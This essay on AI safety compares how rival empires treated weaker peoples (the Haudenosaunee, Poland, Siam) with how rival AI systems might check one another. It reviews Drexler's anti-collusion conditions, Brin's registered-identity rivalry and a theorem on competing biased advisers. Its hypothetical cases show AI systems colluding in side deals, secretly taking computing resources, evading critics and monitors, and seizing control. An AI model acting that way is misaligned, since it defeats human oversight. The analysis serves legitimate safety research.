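The Haudenosaunee, whom Europeans called the Iroquois, were a confederacy of five nations (later six) in what is now upstate New York. They lived between the English traders at Albany and the French on the Saint Lawrence River. Both empires wanted their warriors as allies and feared them as enemies, and the confederacy controlled the easiest route for furs from the Great Lakes to Albany.

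In 1684 the governor of New France, La Barre, marched against the Haudenosaunee with nearly a thousand French soldiers and several hundred native allies. *Iroquoia*, a history of the confederacy from Cornell University Press, recounts how Haudenosaunee leaders asked New York for protection. They appealed to its interests, warning that the French would get all the beaver if they won. New York's governor responded by forbidding them to negotiate with the French and claiming that their country belonged to the English king. They turned out not to need his help, because headwinds, rapids, hunger and sickness ruined La Barre's army before it reached their villages. La Barre still threatened that the French and English would jointly attack all five nations. Otreouti, an Onondaga leader, mocked him for raving in a camp of sick men and told him that the Haudenosaunee depended on neither governor.

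In 1686 the kings of England and France signed a treaty to keep their American colonies out of any European war between them. It also gave the colonial governors power to negotiate with each other (Chiporo, 2017). But a revolution removed the English king two years later, and by 1689 the two countries were at war, which cut short any agreement the governors might have reached about the Haudenosaunee.

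Neither the treaty nor the war kept the Haudenosaunee safe. French armies destroyed Seneca villages in 1687, while the two empires were still at peace. During the war they destroyed Mohawk villages in 1693 and Onondaga and Oneida villages in 1696, and the English did little to stop them. In the summer of 1701 the confederacy then made peace at Montreal with the French and their native allies, and renewed its alliance with the English at Albany. According to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Great Peace of Montreal, 1701*, the Montreal terms let the Haudenosaunee trade freely and buy French goods at a reduced price. In return they accepted a French settlement at Detroit and promised to stay neutral in any war between England and France. Colin Calloway (2002), reviewing Gilles Havard's *The Great Peace of Montreal of 1701*, notes that New York could not prevent this peace and had little choice but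 to accept it.

At Albany, the Haudenosaunee transferred a hunting territory about eight hundred miles long and four hundred wide to the English crown. They expected the English to defend their right to hunt there forever, and did not think they were giving up control of the land. The English later treated the transfer as title to the region. A New York official's map of 1727 labelled it country the Five Nations had conquered, which made it English by extension.

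*Iroquoia* gives an example of how the balance worked from day to day. In the spring of 1711 some Onondaga leaders accepted a large French present of weapons and ammunition, and let the French put up a trading house and chapel near their village. A few weeks later an armed party from Albany arrived to protest. The leaders complained about the price of English gunpowder and asked whether they should defend themselves with bows and arrows. The English gave a present of their own, and other leaders let them pull the French building down. The next year the Onondaga refused to let the English build a fort in its place.

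Neither empire could press the confederacy hard without driving it towards the other. The French governor Vaudreuil at first refused even to build trading posts near the Haudenosaunee, because he expected the Haudenosaunee to use English goods to buy up the furs. *Iroquoia* credits the settlement of 1701 with more than forty years of relative peace, long enough for the villages to recover. Historians still disagree about who gained from the settlement. Calloway reports that William Eccles saw it as a capitulation and a step in a long decline, while José Brandão and William Starna saw it as a triumph of Haudenosaunee diplomacy. Havard thinks the French imposed the peace, but that it left the Haudenosaunee much better off than in 1697.

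The protection had drawbacks even while it lasted. The Haudenosaunee nations competed for European traders and sometimes sabotaged one another. The Mohawk, who lived closest to Albany, joined two failed English expeditions against Canada despite the promise of neutrality, and then needed an English fort in case the French retaliated. By 1720 the French had a blockhouse near Niagara Falls, which they later made the strongest European base on the Great Lakes. A weaker party that is useful to the strong can also make side deals, and these harmed other native peoples. The Encyclopedia of Greater Philadelphia's *Native American-Pennsylvania Relations 1681-1753* records that Pennsylvania took native land with Haudenosaunee permission, and that this helped drive the Lenape to attack its frontier towns in the 1750s.

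British victory ended the arrangement. Montreal fell in 1760, and in the Treaty of Paris of 1763 France gave up Canada and its claims east of the Mississippi, apart from New Orleans. No Haudenosaunee delegate took part. The British commander, Jeffery Amherst, had already cut back the presents of powder and goods because he no longer had to compete with the French for allies. With France gone, the Haudenosaunee won a reprieve through their own force. Many Seneca joined a widespread native war against the British in 1763, and the British restored some of the presents. Partly to avoid more such wars, the British government also barred colonists from settling beyond the Appalachians, though it could not enforce the ban for long.

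The Iroquois tried to stay neutral again when Britain's colonies rebelled. EBSCO's *Indian Delegation Meets with Congress* describes how secret American plans to recruit Iroquois fighters and a British alliance with the Mohawk ended that neutrality and led the confederacy's nations to fight one another. Native peoples had no part in negotiating the 1783 peace treaty. Having two rival powers was not enough to protect the Iroquois, because each wanted their warriors more than their neutrality.

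Ruthenis argues that the strong cut out the weak because the strong negotiate with each other more often. The Haudenosaunee case gives this idea some support, although for a time the weaker party had better access to everyone else. In 1701 the confederacy had envoys at both Montreal and Albany, while the governors waited months for instructions from Europe. La Barre had known so little about the people he threatened that a Jesuit living among the Onondaga had to tell him the five nations were allies. But the deciding talks of 1763 took place in Europe, where the confederacy had no access.

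### The division of Poland

Poland-Lithuania was one of the largest states in Europe, and for half a century before 1772 its neighbours left its territory intact. Russia dominated its politics and preferred influence over the whole country to annexing part of it. Prussia and Austria would not have let Russia take it all. Meanwhile, the neighbours kept Poland weak, and it had little to offer them except as a buffer. Any single member of its parliament could veto legislation, and Russia and Prussia promised each other to preserve that rule. A settlement arranged under Russian pressure in 1717 limited the army to 24,000 men.

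That space lost its value during a crisis over the Ottoman Empire. Russia was winning a war against the Ottomans, and its advance towards the Danube brought it close to war with Austria. Frederick II of Prussia promoted a settlement in which Russia would moderate its demands on the Ottomans and all three powers would take land from Poland instead. They signed the treaties in August 1772, and Poland lost nearly a third of its territory. Frederick gained the land that separated the two main parts of his kingdom, Austria got the most people, and Russia got the largest area.

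Rivalry made this deal easier. The three needed little trust in one another, because each could send its own troops into its own share at once. None had to worry that a neighbour would gain an advantage, since all three grew together. A balance of power requires only that the rivals remain roughly equal, and they can do that while taking matching amounts from a fourth party.

The Poles then looked for an ally among the powers that had taken their land. Prussia had fallen out with Russia and signed a defensive alliance with Poland in March 1790. While Russia was busy with another Ottoman war, the Polish parliament passed a constitution in May 1791 that abolished the veto and strengthened the state. The Ottoman war ended early in 1792, and a Russian army invaded Poland that spring. Prussia refused to help, saying it had made its promise before the Poles changed their constitution. In January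 1793 Prussia joined Russia in a second partition and took a share of Poland's land.

After a Polish uprising in 1794, Russia, Prussia and Austria divided what was left of Poland in 1795. Two years later they agreed to drop the name of the Kingdom of Poland from their titles for good. The three were still rivals, and Prussia and Austria had nearly fought over the last shares, but they had a common interest in keeping what they had taken. A Polish state briefly reappeared in 1807 because Napoleon, who was not part of their agreement, had beaten Prussia and wanted Polish soldiers.

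The partition of Poland is about as close a historical match as one could find for the side deal that Yudkowsky and Ruthenis expect. Maria Theresa, who ruled Austria, objected in private that the first partition was unjust, but she took her share anyway. Frederick of Prussia is supposed to have remarked that the more she wept, the more she took. Her conduct weakens the hope that a little concern for the Poles would have prevented the deal.

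### Siam between two colonies

By the late 1880s Siam, now Thailand, lay between British Burma to the west and French Indochina to the east. It could not have defeated either empire. In July 1893 French gunboats forced their way past the forts at the mouth of its main river and anchored at Bangkok. King Chulalongkorn's government had hoped for British help, but Britain advised it to give in. Siam gave up its claims to the land east of the Mekong River, which makes up most of what is now Laos, and paid an indemnity.

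Britain had not thought that land worth a war with France, but the centre of the country was worth more. Under a treaty of 1855 British merchants traded there at very low duties, and British firms handled most of Bangkok's foreign trade. Britain already had much of what conquest could have brought, without the expense of governing, and stood to lose it if France took over. French rule in Bangkok would also have brought a rival army closer to British Burma and Malaya.

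On 15 January 1896 Britain and France signed a declaration in London that settled their border on the upper Mekong. Each promised not to send troops into the basin of the Chao Phraya, the river on which Bangkok stands, without the other's consent, and not to seek privileges there that the other did not share. Siam did not sign the declaration, which protected it from either power acting alone but did not prevent them from acting together.

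The declaration did not cover Siam's outer territories, and the two empires went on taking them. Siam ceded land to France in 1904, the western provinces of Cambodia to France in 1907, and four Malay states to Britain in 1909. In return, France and Britain each gave up part of their right to try their own subjects outside Siamese courts, and Britain lent money for a railway. The Lao, Cambodian and Malay rulers of these lands, who had paid tribute to Bangkok, had little say in these transfers.

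Chulalongkorn made good use of his position. He brought the provinces under central ministries, so foreigners had fewer disorders to cite as a reason to intervene. He sent his sons to study in Europe, and from 1892 he employed Gustave Rolin-Jaequemyns, a Belgian authority on international law, as his general adviser. Another commenter under Ruthenis's essay wondered whether leaders who had studied abroad might gain some of the informal contacts that weaker countries lack, but doubted that this would close the gap. Siam fits that guess quite well. Its government understood what the two empires wanted and could negotiate the terms of each concession, but it still had no part in the talks of 1896.

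The arrangement ended when a third power, Japan, overtook the guarantors. Germany defeated France in 1940, and Japanese troops landed in Thailand in December 1941. Thailand stopped fighting within hours and became Japan's ally. By then, the centre of the country had been safe from both guarantors for about 45 years, counting from the declaration.

### What indifferent rivals were worth to the weak

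Rival powers divided Poland and left central Siam alone for the same reason, to avoid fighting one another. Dividing Poland ended a dangerous quarrel and gave each power land next to its own, whereas dividing central Siam would have started a quarrel over a country whose trade Britain already enjoyed. The outcome in both cases depended on whether a buffer served the powers' interests better than the alternatives, not on whether they hated each other or what they thought of the people concerned.

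The weaker side had some influence over this, and the Haudenosaunee and the Siamese used it with skill. They gained time, roughly 60 years for the Haudenosaunee and 45 for the Siamese, and better terms than a single empire would have given them. Neither could make the arrangement permanent, because it depended on a balance between outsiders and ended when one rival defeated the other or a newcomer arrived. Three well-known episodes can't show how often such protection succeeds, and Siam is famous partly because so few of its neighbours stayed independent.

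If AI systems treated people in the same way, checks between rival systems might gain people valuable time to learn how to give AI systems better aims. Sixty years would probably be enough, but a balance among AI systems might be much shorter, because a new model can overtake its rivals in months.

These empires were never entirely without care for weaker peoples, so the comparison may be too favourable. *Iroquoia* describes colonial patrons who listened to Mohawk complaints and took them up with officials in Albany. Some of these ties were personal, and they gave the Mohawk a hearing that a purely calculating empire might have refused. An AI system that gave people no weight would contain no such patrons. But Maria Theresa's misgivings show that an individual's sympathy may count for little when a rival will take whatever an empire declines.

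The gap in ability between the empires and the weaker peoples was also far smaller than the one people fear between AI and humans. La Barre's soldiers starved on a route that the Haudenosaunee knew well, and Otreouti could see what the French intended. The empires needed native hunters for furs and Siamese farmers for rice, and could not easily have replaced either. The weaker peoples could understand the bargains they were offered, hurt anyone who broke one, and supply something the empires could not make. People have all of these advantages over today's AI systems to some degree. An AI system that did not need human labour and could plan in ways people could not follow would leave people in a weaker position than Poland's in 1772, because the Poles at least knew what their neighbours wanted.

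## Two proposals that do not rely on care

Eric Drexler would have AI systems check one another if they want nothing beyond their current task. Side deals usually depend on interests that outlast any treaty, like those of the empires that spared Siam and divided Poland, and a system without such interests has little use for a share of next year's gains. David Brin, a physicist and science-fiction writer, expects AI systems to want things and would reward them for exposing one another. Neither proposal requires the systems to care about people, so if either works, rival AI systems can check one another without such care.

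### Drexler's four jobs

In the talk *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018), Drexler described AI systems as performing services "in bounded time with bounded resources". He rejects the common picture of advanced AI as a single mind that plans and acts by itself. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review*, on his later report, also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, compares AI services to machinery. Evolution had to fit running, lifting and fighting into one human body, but engineers could make the car, the crane and the gun separately. Similarly, an AI service might run election campaigns better than any person but be useless at designing rockets.

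Drexler explains in *The Open Agency Model* (2023) that he is dividing up roles, and that even a very capable general model could fill any of them. He wants to avoid a system that forms its own plan, hides it and then acts on it.

*AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (Drexler, 2025) names four jobs: proposing plans, choosing one, carrying it out and overseeing the work. Suppose the city needs a new water treatment plant. The council states the capacity, site and budget, and several generative models compete to propose plans. They might produce thirty, from which the council will choose one. Other systems compete to criticise the plans. One works out what would happen in a flood, and another checks whether local firms could repair the pumps.

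The council then chooses a plan, with advice from AI systems that compete to point out problems. Specialised agents, rather than the system that wrote the plan, carry it out in steps, each with its own budget and deadline. One orders the pumps. Another directs the machines that pour the foundations, and its job ends when the concrete has set. Separate systems report to the council on spending, progress and compliance with regulations. If the foundations cost too much, the council asks for revised plans. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler points out that people already organise important projects this way.

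Suppose one designer wants computing capacity for itself, so it adds a large computer hall to the plant and labels it a control room. The scheme works only if its design beats the other twenty-nine and no critic asks why a water plant needs so many processors. The purchasing agent must also buy them without comment, and the overseers must approve the bill. The designer must still have a way to use the hall when the builders finish it two years later. When the city had only a planner and an auditor, the planner needed only the auditor to stay silent.

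### When a side deal fails

This division of labour would achieve little if all the systems conspired. Drexler therefore asks what conditions would make collusion "a losing strategy for even the most self-interested superintelligent ...". He listed these conditions in his report and republished the list in 2022 and 2025. The table shows them alongside the treatment plant example.

| Collusion is easier with | Collusion is harder with | At the treatment plant |
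|---|---|---|
| Few systems | Many systems | Eight critics review each design instead of one |
| A plot that works without everyone | A plot that one defector can ruin | Any critic can bring a fault to the council |
| Similar systems with similar aims | Different histories and opposed tasks | Critics come from several developers, who reward them for finding faults |
| Free communication | A few limited channels | A critic receives the drawings and no other message from the designer |
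| Repeated dealings and visible actions | Single decisions that others can barely observe | A critic does not remember the last design it reviewed |
| Shared knowledge of all this | Little shared knowledge of the situation | A critic cannot tell who else is reviewing the design |

The condition on repeated dealings would prevent a tacit bargain between planner and auditor. A critic with no memory of March cannot return the favour in April or punish a partner that broke the deal. Drexler thinks developers have ordinary reasons to meet most of these conditions. They get more reliable results by applying a fixed model to one problem after another, and better designs by using several different proposers and harsh critics. If he is right, the protection would take little extra effort.

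Adding systems helps only when a plot needs all of them. In the comments on Drexler's 2022 proposal, one commenter noted that dictators keep their inner circles small because a rebel in a large circle can more easily gather enough support for a coup. Some invented numbers show why Drexler and the commenter could both be right. Suppose each system would join a plot with probability 0.3, independently of the others. If hiding a fault requires every system to stay silent, the chance that they all do is 0.3^5, or about 0.24 per cent, with five systems and about one in 29 billion with twenty. But if any five systems are enough to seize the plant by force, the chance that at least five are willing rises from 0.24 per cent with five systems to about 76 per cent with twenty. Extra critics therefore help the council learn about faults more than they help it stay in control. If the extra systems also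 operate machinery, they could make a seizure easier.

Other participants doubted that developers could meet the conditions. Copies of one model may have no reason to betray each other. Many systems will communicate over the internet because businesses want them to, and language models share a lot of knowledge because they learn from much of the same text. Drexler replied that he was claiming only that some arrangements prevent collusion, which examples of failing arrangements do not refute. For example, people could treat several copies as a single source of information and use other models as critics. One participant answered that the likelihood of failure still matters because people have to decide which approaches to pursue, and Drexler agreed.

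Drexler also considered the case that most worries Yudkowsky, in which systems are clever enough to infer that others like them exist and to cooperate without exchanging messages. He answered that such systems would also infer that systems unlike them exist, some assigned to catch them, and would see that a plot was risky. This seems reasonable as long as the systems really differ and none can examine the others' workings.

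People have to maintain nearly all of these conditions. They decide which models review a design, what each one receives and what it may remember. Drexler acknowledges that his argument assumes developers can restrict the information that reaches AI systems in training and in use. His protection against self-interested systems therefore relies on human leverage instead of care, and it lasts only as long as people can enforce the restrictions.

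### Systems with no long-term aims

Drexler has another argument that depends less on leverage. If AI systems have no long-term aims, they have nothing to conspire for. In *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (2025), he argues that people expect AI systems to have such aims because of their experience with animals. Evolution worked on whole organisms, and any that failed to keep themselves alive left no descendants. Developers instead adjust a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that it makes fewer errors on its training tasks. They also choose among designs and training methods by how useful the results are. Neither process requires the system to preserve itself.

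Drexler calls the usual result responsive agency, in which a system applies its intelligence when someone gives it a task or a role. It may pursue a goal skilfully within the task without having any goal outside it. He writes that a system trained to win a game is not trained to want to play often, or at all. In *What Does AI Want?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry cites Drexler and similarly writes that language models will "just sit there impassively until the end of time" if nobody asks them anything.

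Writers on AI risk often argue that almost any goal gives a system a reason to preserve itself and gather resources, because it can achieve little once it is switched off. Drexler accepts this for systems that act on final goals, but not for systems that can merely reason about them. If the auditor in the water system were a critic concerned only with the drawings in front of it, the gains from a takeover would be worth 0 to it instead of 1, so a side deal would be worth nothing even if it were certain to succeed.

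However, a critic that would gain nothing from a plot also has no motive to expose it. Madison wanted ambition to make officials guard their offices, but this critic has no ambition, and competition in Drexler's design mainly determines which outputs people use. The critic would report the computer hall because training had made it good at finding faults. It would have no motive to look for kinds of danger that its training never covered, whereas an ambitious or caring rival might.

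Drexler does not think that systems without aims are safe either. Developers select for what pleases people, and he worries that AI systems will become very good at pleasing people in ways that damage their judgment, as social media feeds already do. The council's critics could fail the council in this way without any side deal. If each critic had learned that councillors like to hear that a project is on schedule, they might all play down a delay.

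### Whether a system without aims is misaligned

Like an indifferent AI, a system with no goals of its own gives people no weight, but it cannot use them as a means to anything. The same is true of a crane, and nobody would call a crane thoroughly misaligned. That term fits systems whose only goal is to make staples or paperclips, because they would gain by taking what people need.

Drexler's argument about aims therefore gives a reason to think developers need not build thoroughly misaligned systems. It does not show that such systems would check one another. Only his conditions against collusion apply to systems that pursue their own ends, and people have to enforce those conditions.

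Drexler still relies on some alignment. He hopes to reduce risk by "leveraging imperfect alignment achieved at the level of individual systems", and *The Open Agency Model* discusses AI systems that "usually do approximately what humans intend". A critic that looks for faults whenever the council asks is doing what the council wants, though it does not care what happens to the council. Drexler's critics have no partial alignment if the term means care, but they need a fair amount if it includes reliably doing a task that people set. Developers still have to achieve this weaker kind of alignment.

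Researchers would also have to confirm that a system has no long-term aims, which is about as hard as confirming that it cares. Drexler's view has one advantage, which is that developers only have to avoid creating long-term aims, whereas they would have to instil care. How reassuring this is depends on whether developers are trying to avoid creating such aims.

### Agents that keep working

Many companies are not. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 had kept working on complex tasks for more than thirty hours. Coding agents now on sale run programs, leave notes for later sessions and start other agents to share the work. *AI Risks, Jobs and the Future of Humanity*, an extract from Brin's 2026 book in Metro Silicon Valley, quotes a prediction by the former Google head Eric Schmidt that there will be millions of agents, which will eventually "start to work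 together". It also reports a forecast by Paolo Ardoino, who runs the digital currency company Tether, of a trillion agents with their own wallets within a decade. Both are guesses by people in the technology business, but agents already communicate on a large scale. MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in one incident.

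An agent can work for thirty hours without having a long-term aim, since it may finish the program and stop. Drexler expects AI systems to keep knowledge and skills from one task to the next, but argues that this requires no lasting self with an interest in its own survival. In his example, many copies of a system learn from their combined experience, although no single copy persists as an individual.

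But even if he is right about this, letting agents keep notes and message each other undermines his conditions against collusion. An agent can remember that another agent let its mistake through last week without having a will to survive. Its decisions are then no longer isolated, and agents that message each other have more than a few channels between them. Drexler expected developers to use models without memory for ordinary practical reasons, but customers now have such reasons to prefer models with memory.

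Drexler accepts that some systems will behave as if they had lasting goals. They may learn this from training that rewards them for results in an environment, or by imitating the people in their training text, who want power and fear death. Designers may also build in persistent goals, and he considers economic pressure on companies even worse. He calls this contingent agency because it depends on choices that people could make differently. That is fair, but an avoidable danger is still serious if each company expects its competitors to go ahead. The review *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* similarly interprets Drexler's work as showing that advanced AI need not be agentic, but notes that there may be pressures toward agency.

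Nate Soares thinks the trouble is more fundamental than commercial choice. In *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, he agrees that language models do not seem to have preferences that stay coherent over time, unless a surrounding program gets them to act as though they did. He does not find this reassuring, because he thinks they also cannot yet do the hardest long tasks. To finish a project lasting years, a system would have to keep finding ways around unforeseen obstacles. Soares would say that such a system "wants" the outcome, by which he means that it persistently steers towards it, whatever is going on inside.

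One reply to Soares is that a person could ask a system at each step which action would best serve the goal, instead of handing it the goal once. Drexler's design works much like this. The council holds the aim of building a treatment plant, and the AI systems answer its questions one at a time. People could ask these questions unless projects became very fast or very complicated. The council would then need an automated manager to ask them, and that manager would be pursuing the long-term aim.

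Soares has also told Drexler that splitting up the work may only move the problem. He thinks either the separate services are too limited to matter, or one of them does so much of the thinking that developers have to align it after all. In the treatment plant, that would probably be the system that proposes the designs. Drexler would answer that even a brilliant design system still cannot choose its own plan or carry it out. That restriction helps less if the critics cannot understand the design.

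Readers of *The Open Agency Model* worried that an organisation that waits for people to decide might be too slow to stop a dangerous AI system that acts without waiting. A defender of the proposal estimated that running many systems instead of one would take 10 to 20 times as much computing hardware, and thought companies liable for mistakes would pay for it. Another worry was that every part, even if mostly aligned, would face pressure to seek a larger budget. Drexler accepts single agents for quick tasks such as driving. For a factory, he thinks that merging planning, decisions and auditing into one opaque process would be costly and would simplify nothing.

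To prepare for the danger from stronger systems, Drexler suggested in the exchange with Yudkowsky that people use systems with limited roles to design and test defences, and build those defences before they need them. Stronger systems could then plan whatever they liked "but with limited effect". The defences would preserve human leverage by physical means, but only if people finished them in time. Owen Cotton-Barratt writes in *How and why to read Drexler on AI* that Drexler is describing what people could build rather than predicting what they will build, and that he says little about many important questions.

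### Brin's registered rivals

Brin expects AI systems to develop interests of their own. In *Anticipating Artificial Intelligence*, he argues that rules, whether preached by priests or programmed into robots, never restrained the powerful well until ordinary people had practical ways to hold them to account. His 2023 WIRED essay, *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else*, proposes setting AI systems against each other, as societies already do with lawyers and companies. He thinks only AI systems will be quick enough to catch each other cheating.

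Brin returned to the idea in January 2026 in *The future is not determined by AI's capabilities* (Brin, 2026). He dismisses kill switches, coercive programming, and teaching ethics to systems that find countless counterexamples in their training material. But he also counts the way people raise children among the tools for aligning AI. Parents usually hope their children will come to care about others, so he may not mean to rely on rivalry alone.

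Brin argues that rivals can hold each other to account only if each is a separate individual. He thinks none of the forms people tend to imagine for AI offers a way to hold it accountable, whether it is the property of a few giant companies or governments, something that copies itself without limit, or one all-powerful machine. He proposes that each powerful system keep a "Soul Kernel" in a particular piece of hardware, though most of the system's work could run elsewhere. A customer or a rival could query the kernel, much like checking a driver's licence, to confirm which system it was dealing with. A weaker system would need a registered one to vouch for it.

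Suppose the system that designed the treatment plant has its kernel in the county's data centre. A rival studies the plans, finds the unexplained computer hall and reports the designer. The rival is rewarded with more memory or processing power. If the accusation holds up, the designer may lose its kernel, and others will refuse to do business with it until it finds a new host or offers an improved version of itself. Nobody has to list the forbidden acts in advance, so a rival can report misconduct that no regulator foresaw. Brin declines to design the courts that would hear such cases.

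A simple fraud shows why the identities matter. Two systems could agree that one will plant a small fault and the other will report it, and then split the reward. If the reward is r and the penalty for the culprit is f, the pair gains r − f each time, so they profit whenever f is smaller than r. For a system that can copy itself and carry on under a new name, f is close to zero. Brin does not discuss this case, but a kernel that is hard to replace would make the penalty a real loss.

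Another difficulty is that Brin wants the rivals to be roughly equal in strength, but a system that earns processing power for its reports becomes stronger than the others. If two systems start out equal and each successful report adds ten per cent to a system's processing power, one that makes 25 more successful reports than its rival ends up with almost eleven times as much. The weaker system may then be unable to catch the stronger one. Whoever sets the rewards could limit them or take some back, so the proposal depends heavily on who that is.

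### Who pays the informers

At first, people would check the reports and decide the rewards. The council can send an engineer to check a report about a data centre, and it can refuse to reward a false one. But Brin hopes that rivalry will keep working once AI systems are too clever for human regulators to follow. By then an accusation may concern a chemical process that no engineer understands, and the council may reward the more persuasive system. If the systems also run the data centres, they can take the memory they want without reporting anyone.

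Brin gives several reasons why very capable systems might cooperate anyway. A refusal to do business with unregistered systems can spread faster than any law, and he expects "humans and institutions and friendly AIs" to refuse. But a boycott by people works only while AI systems need human customers, and a friendly AI presumably has some of the good will that the proposal was supposed to do without. Brin also borrows the internet pioneer Vinton Cerf's point that no democracy could give votes to something that can copy itself endlessly, so AI systems that want citizenship have a reason to become individuals. This gives people leverage as long as they are the ones who grant citizenship.

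Finally, Brin suggests that AI systems may see that a competitive society serves their interests better than chaos or tyranny. They might well, but like Hanson's law-abiding robots, they could keep such a society for themselves and exclude people. Brin's account of history suggests the same weakness. He says accountability succeeded because of tools "in the hands of former serfs and slaves and subjects" who had become citizens. Under his proposal, people would be in the position of those subjects, but the AI systems would hold most of the tools. Brin ends his essay by saying he does not know whether the idea will work, only that nothing else can.

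The two proposals call for opposite designs. Drexler wants systems that remember little and have no lasting identity, so that they cannot bargain with one another, whereas Brin wants lasting individuals who can be rewarded or punished. Many of the agents now on sale meet neither requirement, because they keep notes between sessions and run as large numbers of interchangeable copies. Such agents could remember a side deal, and penalizing one copy for breaking the rules would have very little effect on the others.

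## Competing advisers whose biases cancel out

Drexler wanted something like a theorem before anyone dismissed the idea of AI systems checking one another. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) prove that a person who can consult several badly biased advisers may do almost as well as with a perfectly aligned one, provided that the advisers' biases cancel out. They mostly attribute the motives to AI companies, but the mathematics is the same if the advisers are AI systems that learned the wrong aims in training.

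### How the game works

A user has to choose an action, and the best choice depends on facts she does not know. Several advisers know more than she does, and each has its own preferences about what she should do. The game has four steps:

1. Each adviser commits to a conversation rule, which settles how it will answer anything the user might say, given what it knows. This represents a company that finishes training a model and releases it.
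2. The user studies the rules and decides how to use the advisers. In one version of the game she talks to all of them. In another she tests them all and then hires only the best.
3. A particular case comes up. The user discusses it with her adviser or advisers, and then acts.
4. The user and every adviser get whatever value they attach to that action in that case. Advisers she did not hire gain or lose from her choice too.

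The advisers try to influence what the user does, whereas systems in a debate try to be declared the winner. Collina and colleagues look for Nash equilibria, which are sets of conversation rules where no adviser can do better by changing only its own rule. A game can have several equilibria, and the paper's guarantee covers even the one worst for the user.

### Market alignment

The guarantee depends on market alignment, which holds if there are weights w₁, w₂, …, w_k and a constant c such that, for every action a and every state of the world y,

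|w₁U₁(a, y) + w₂U₂(a, y) + … + w_kU_k(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

Here k is the number of advisers, and Uᵢ(a, y) is the value that adviser i places on the user taking action a when the facts are y. The user's own value for that outcome is u(a, y). All these values run from 0 to 1. The weights are nonnegative and add up to 1. The constant c shifts the value of every outcome by the same amount, so it doesn't change which action looks best. The largest remaining gap between the user's values and the advisers' weighted average is ε.

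Mathematicians call the set of all such weighted averages the convex hull of the advisers' preferences. With two advisers it is like the line between two points, and with three, a triangle. Market alignment means that the user's preferences lie inside the hull or close to it. A new adviser can enlarge the hull but never shrink it, so the condition becomes easier to meet as more kinds of adviser become available. The weights only have to exist, and nobody has to know them or use them to combine the advice.

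### Two drug companies

Collina and colleagues give the example of a doctor who consults AI systems built by drug companies. Each system's objective favors the patient's recovery, but also favors prescriptions of its own company's drug. Their example has no numbers, so suppose there are two drugs and half of the patients need each one. The right drug is worth 0.6 to the doctor and the wrong one 0.4. Each adviser's payoff is the same as the doctor's, plus 0.3 when she prescribes its company's drug and minus 0.3 when she prescribes the other company's.

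| Patient needs | Doctor prescribes | Value to doctor | Value to adviser A | Value to adviser B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | Drug A | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Drug A | Drug B | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Drug B | Drug A | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Drug B | Drug B | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

Adviser A prefers drug A even for a patient who needs drug B, so the doctor could not rely on it alone. Adviser B is equally biased toward drug B. But in every row, the average of the two advisers' values equals the doctor's value, so the condition holds with a weight of one half on each adviser and ε = 0.

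Suppose both advisers say nothing useful and the doctor prescribes drug A to everyone. She is right half the time and gets 0.5 on average, while adviser A gets 0.8 and adviser B gets 0.2. If B switches to honest advice, the doctor will follow it because doing so raises her average to 0.6. B also gets 0.6 (the average of 0.3 and 0.9), up from 0.2. B therefore has a selfish reason to tell the truth, even though the truth sends half the patients to its competitor.

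With the switch, B gains 0.4 and A loses 0.2, so the advisers gain 0.1 on average. The doctor also gains 0.1, because the advisers' average always equals the doctor's value. Therefore, whenever honest advice would help the doctor, at least one adviser gains by giving it.

### Why the user loses at most 2ε

The proof generalizes this observation and is simplest in the version where the user hires one adviser. Let V* be what she would get from a perfectly aligned adviser with the same knowledge, and V what she gets in some equilibrium.

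1. Suppose, for the sake of contradiction, that V is lower than V* by more than 2ε.
2. Any adviser could adopt the conversation rule that a perfectly aligned one would use. The user would then hire it, since it offers more than she now gets. The outcome would be the same whichever adviser did this.
3. The advisers are in equilibrium, so none of them gains by doing it. Each adviser's value under the aligned rule is therefore no higher than its value now.
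4. Multiply each adviser's values by its weight and add them up. The weighted total under the aligned rule is also no higher than the weighted total now.
5. By market alignment, each weighted total is within ε of the user's value minus c. The total under the aligned rule is therefore at least V* − c − ε, and the total now is at most V − c + ε.
6. So V* − c − ε ≤ V − c + ε. The constant drops out, which leaves V ≥ V* − 2ε and contradicts the first step.

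The gap ε counts twice because the weighted average could be up to ε too low for the aligned outcome and up to ε too high for the present one. If an aligned adviser would give the doctor 0.6 and ε is 0.05, she gets at least 0.6 − 2(0.05) = 0.5.

When the user listens to all the advisers, the same bound holds if we also assume that she acts the same way whichever adviser tells her the truth. This is true whenever a single honest adviser could tell her which action is best. Another version covers a user who makes mistakes, picking better actions more often but not always. Her guarantee is much weaker in practice. To ensure that her estimates for just two actions are within 0.1 of the best possible estimates 99 per cent of the time, the formula gives about 600 trillion rounds of conversation. Real conversations may settle far sooner, but the proof does not guarantee it.

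The advisers must also take their rivals into account. Collina and colleagues show this with a judge who hears a prosecutor and a defence lawyer. Two-thirds of defendants are guilty. The judge values a right verdict at 2 and a wrong one at 1. The prosecutor values only convictions, at 2 if the defendant is guilty and 1 if innocent. The defence lawyer values only acquittals, at 2 if the defendant is innocent and 1 if guilty. The two lawyers' values add up exactly to the judge's.

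Suppose each lawyer acts as if the other did not exist. The prosecutor reveals nothing, because a judge who knows nothing will convict. The defence lawyer calls every innocent defendant innocent, along with half of the guilty ones, and the judge finds this just believable enough to acquit them all. The judge then gets a third of the verdicts wrong. A prosecutor who knew what the defence was doing would gain by telling the truth, since this would double the number of guilty people convicted. Drexler would prevent side deals by keeping a critic from knowing who else is reviewing a design, but the critic would still need to expect that somebody else is.

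### Some advisers must be partly aligned, but not each

To see how much care the theorem requires, write each adviser's preferences as

Uᵢ = αᵢW + bᵢ

where W is the user's welfare, αᵢ is the weight adviser i gives it, and bᵢ is everything else the adviser wants, which has nothing to do with whether people do well. The weighted sum of all the advisers' preferences is then

(w₁α₁ + … + w_kα_k)W + (w₁b₁ + … + w_kb_k)

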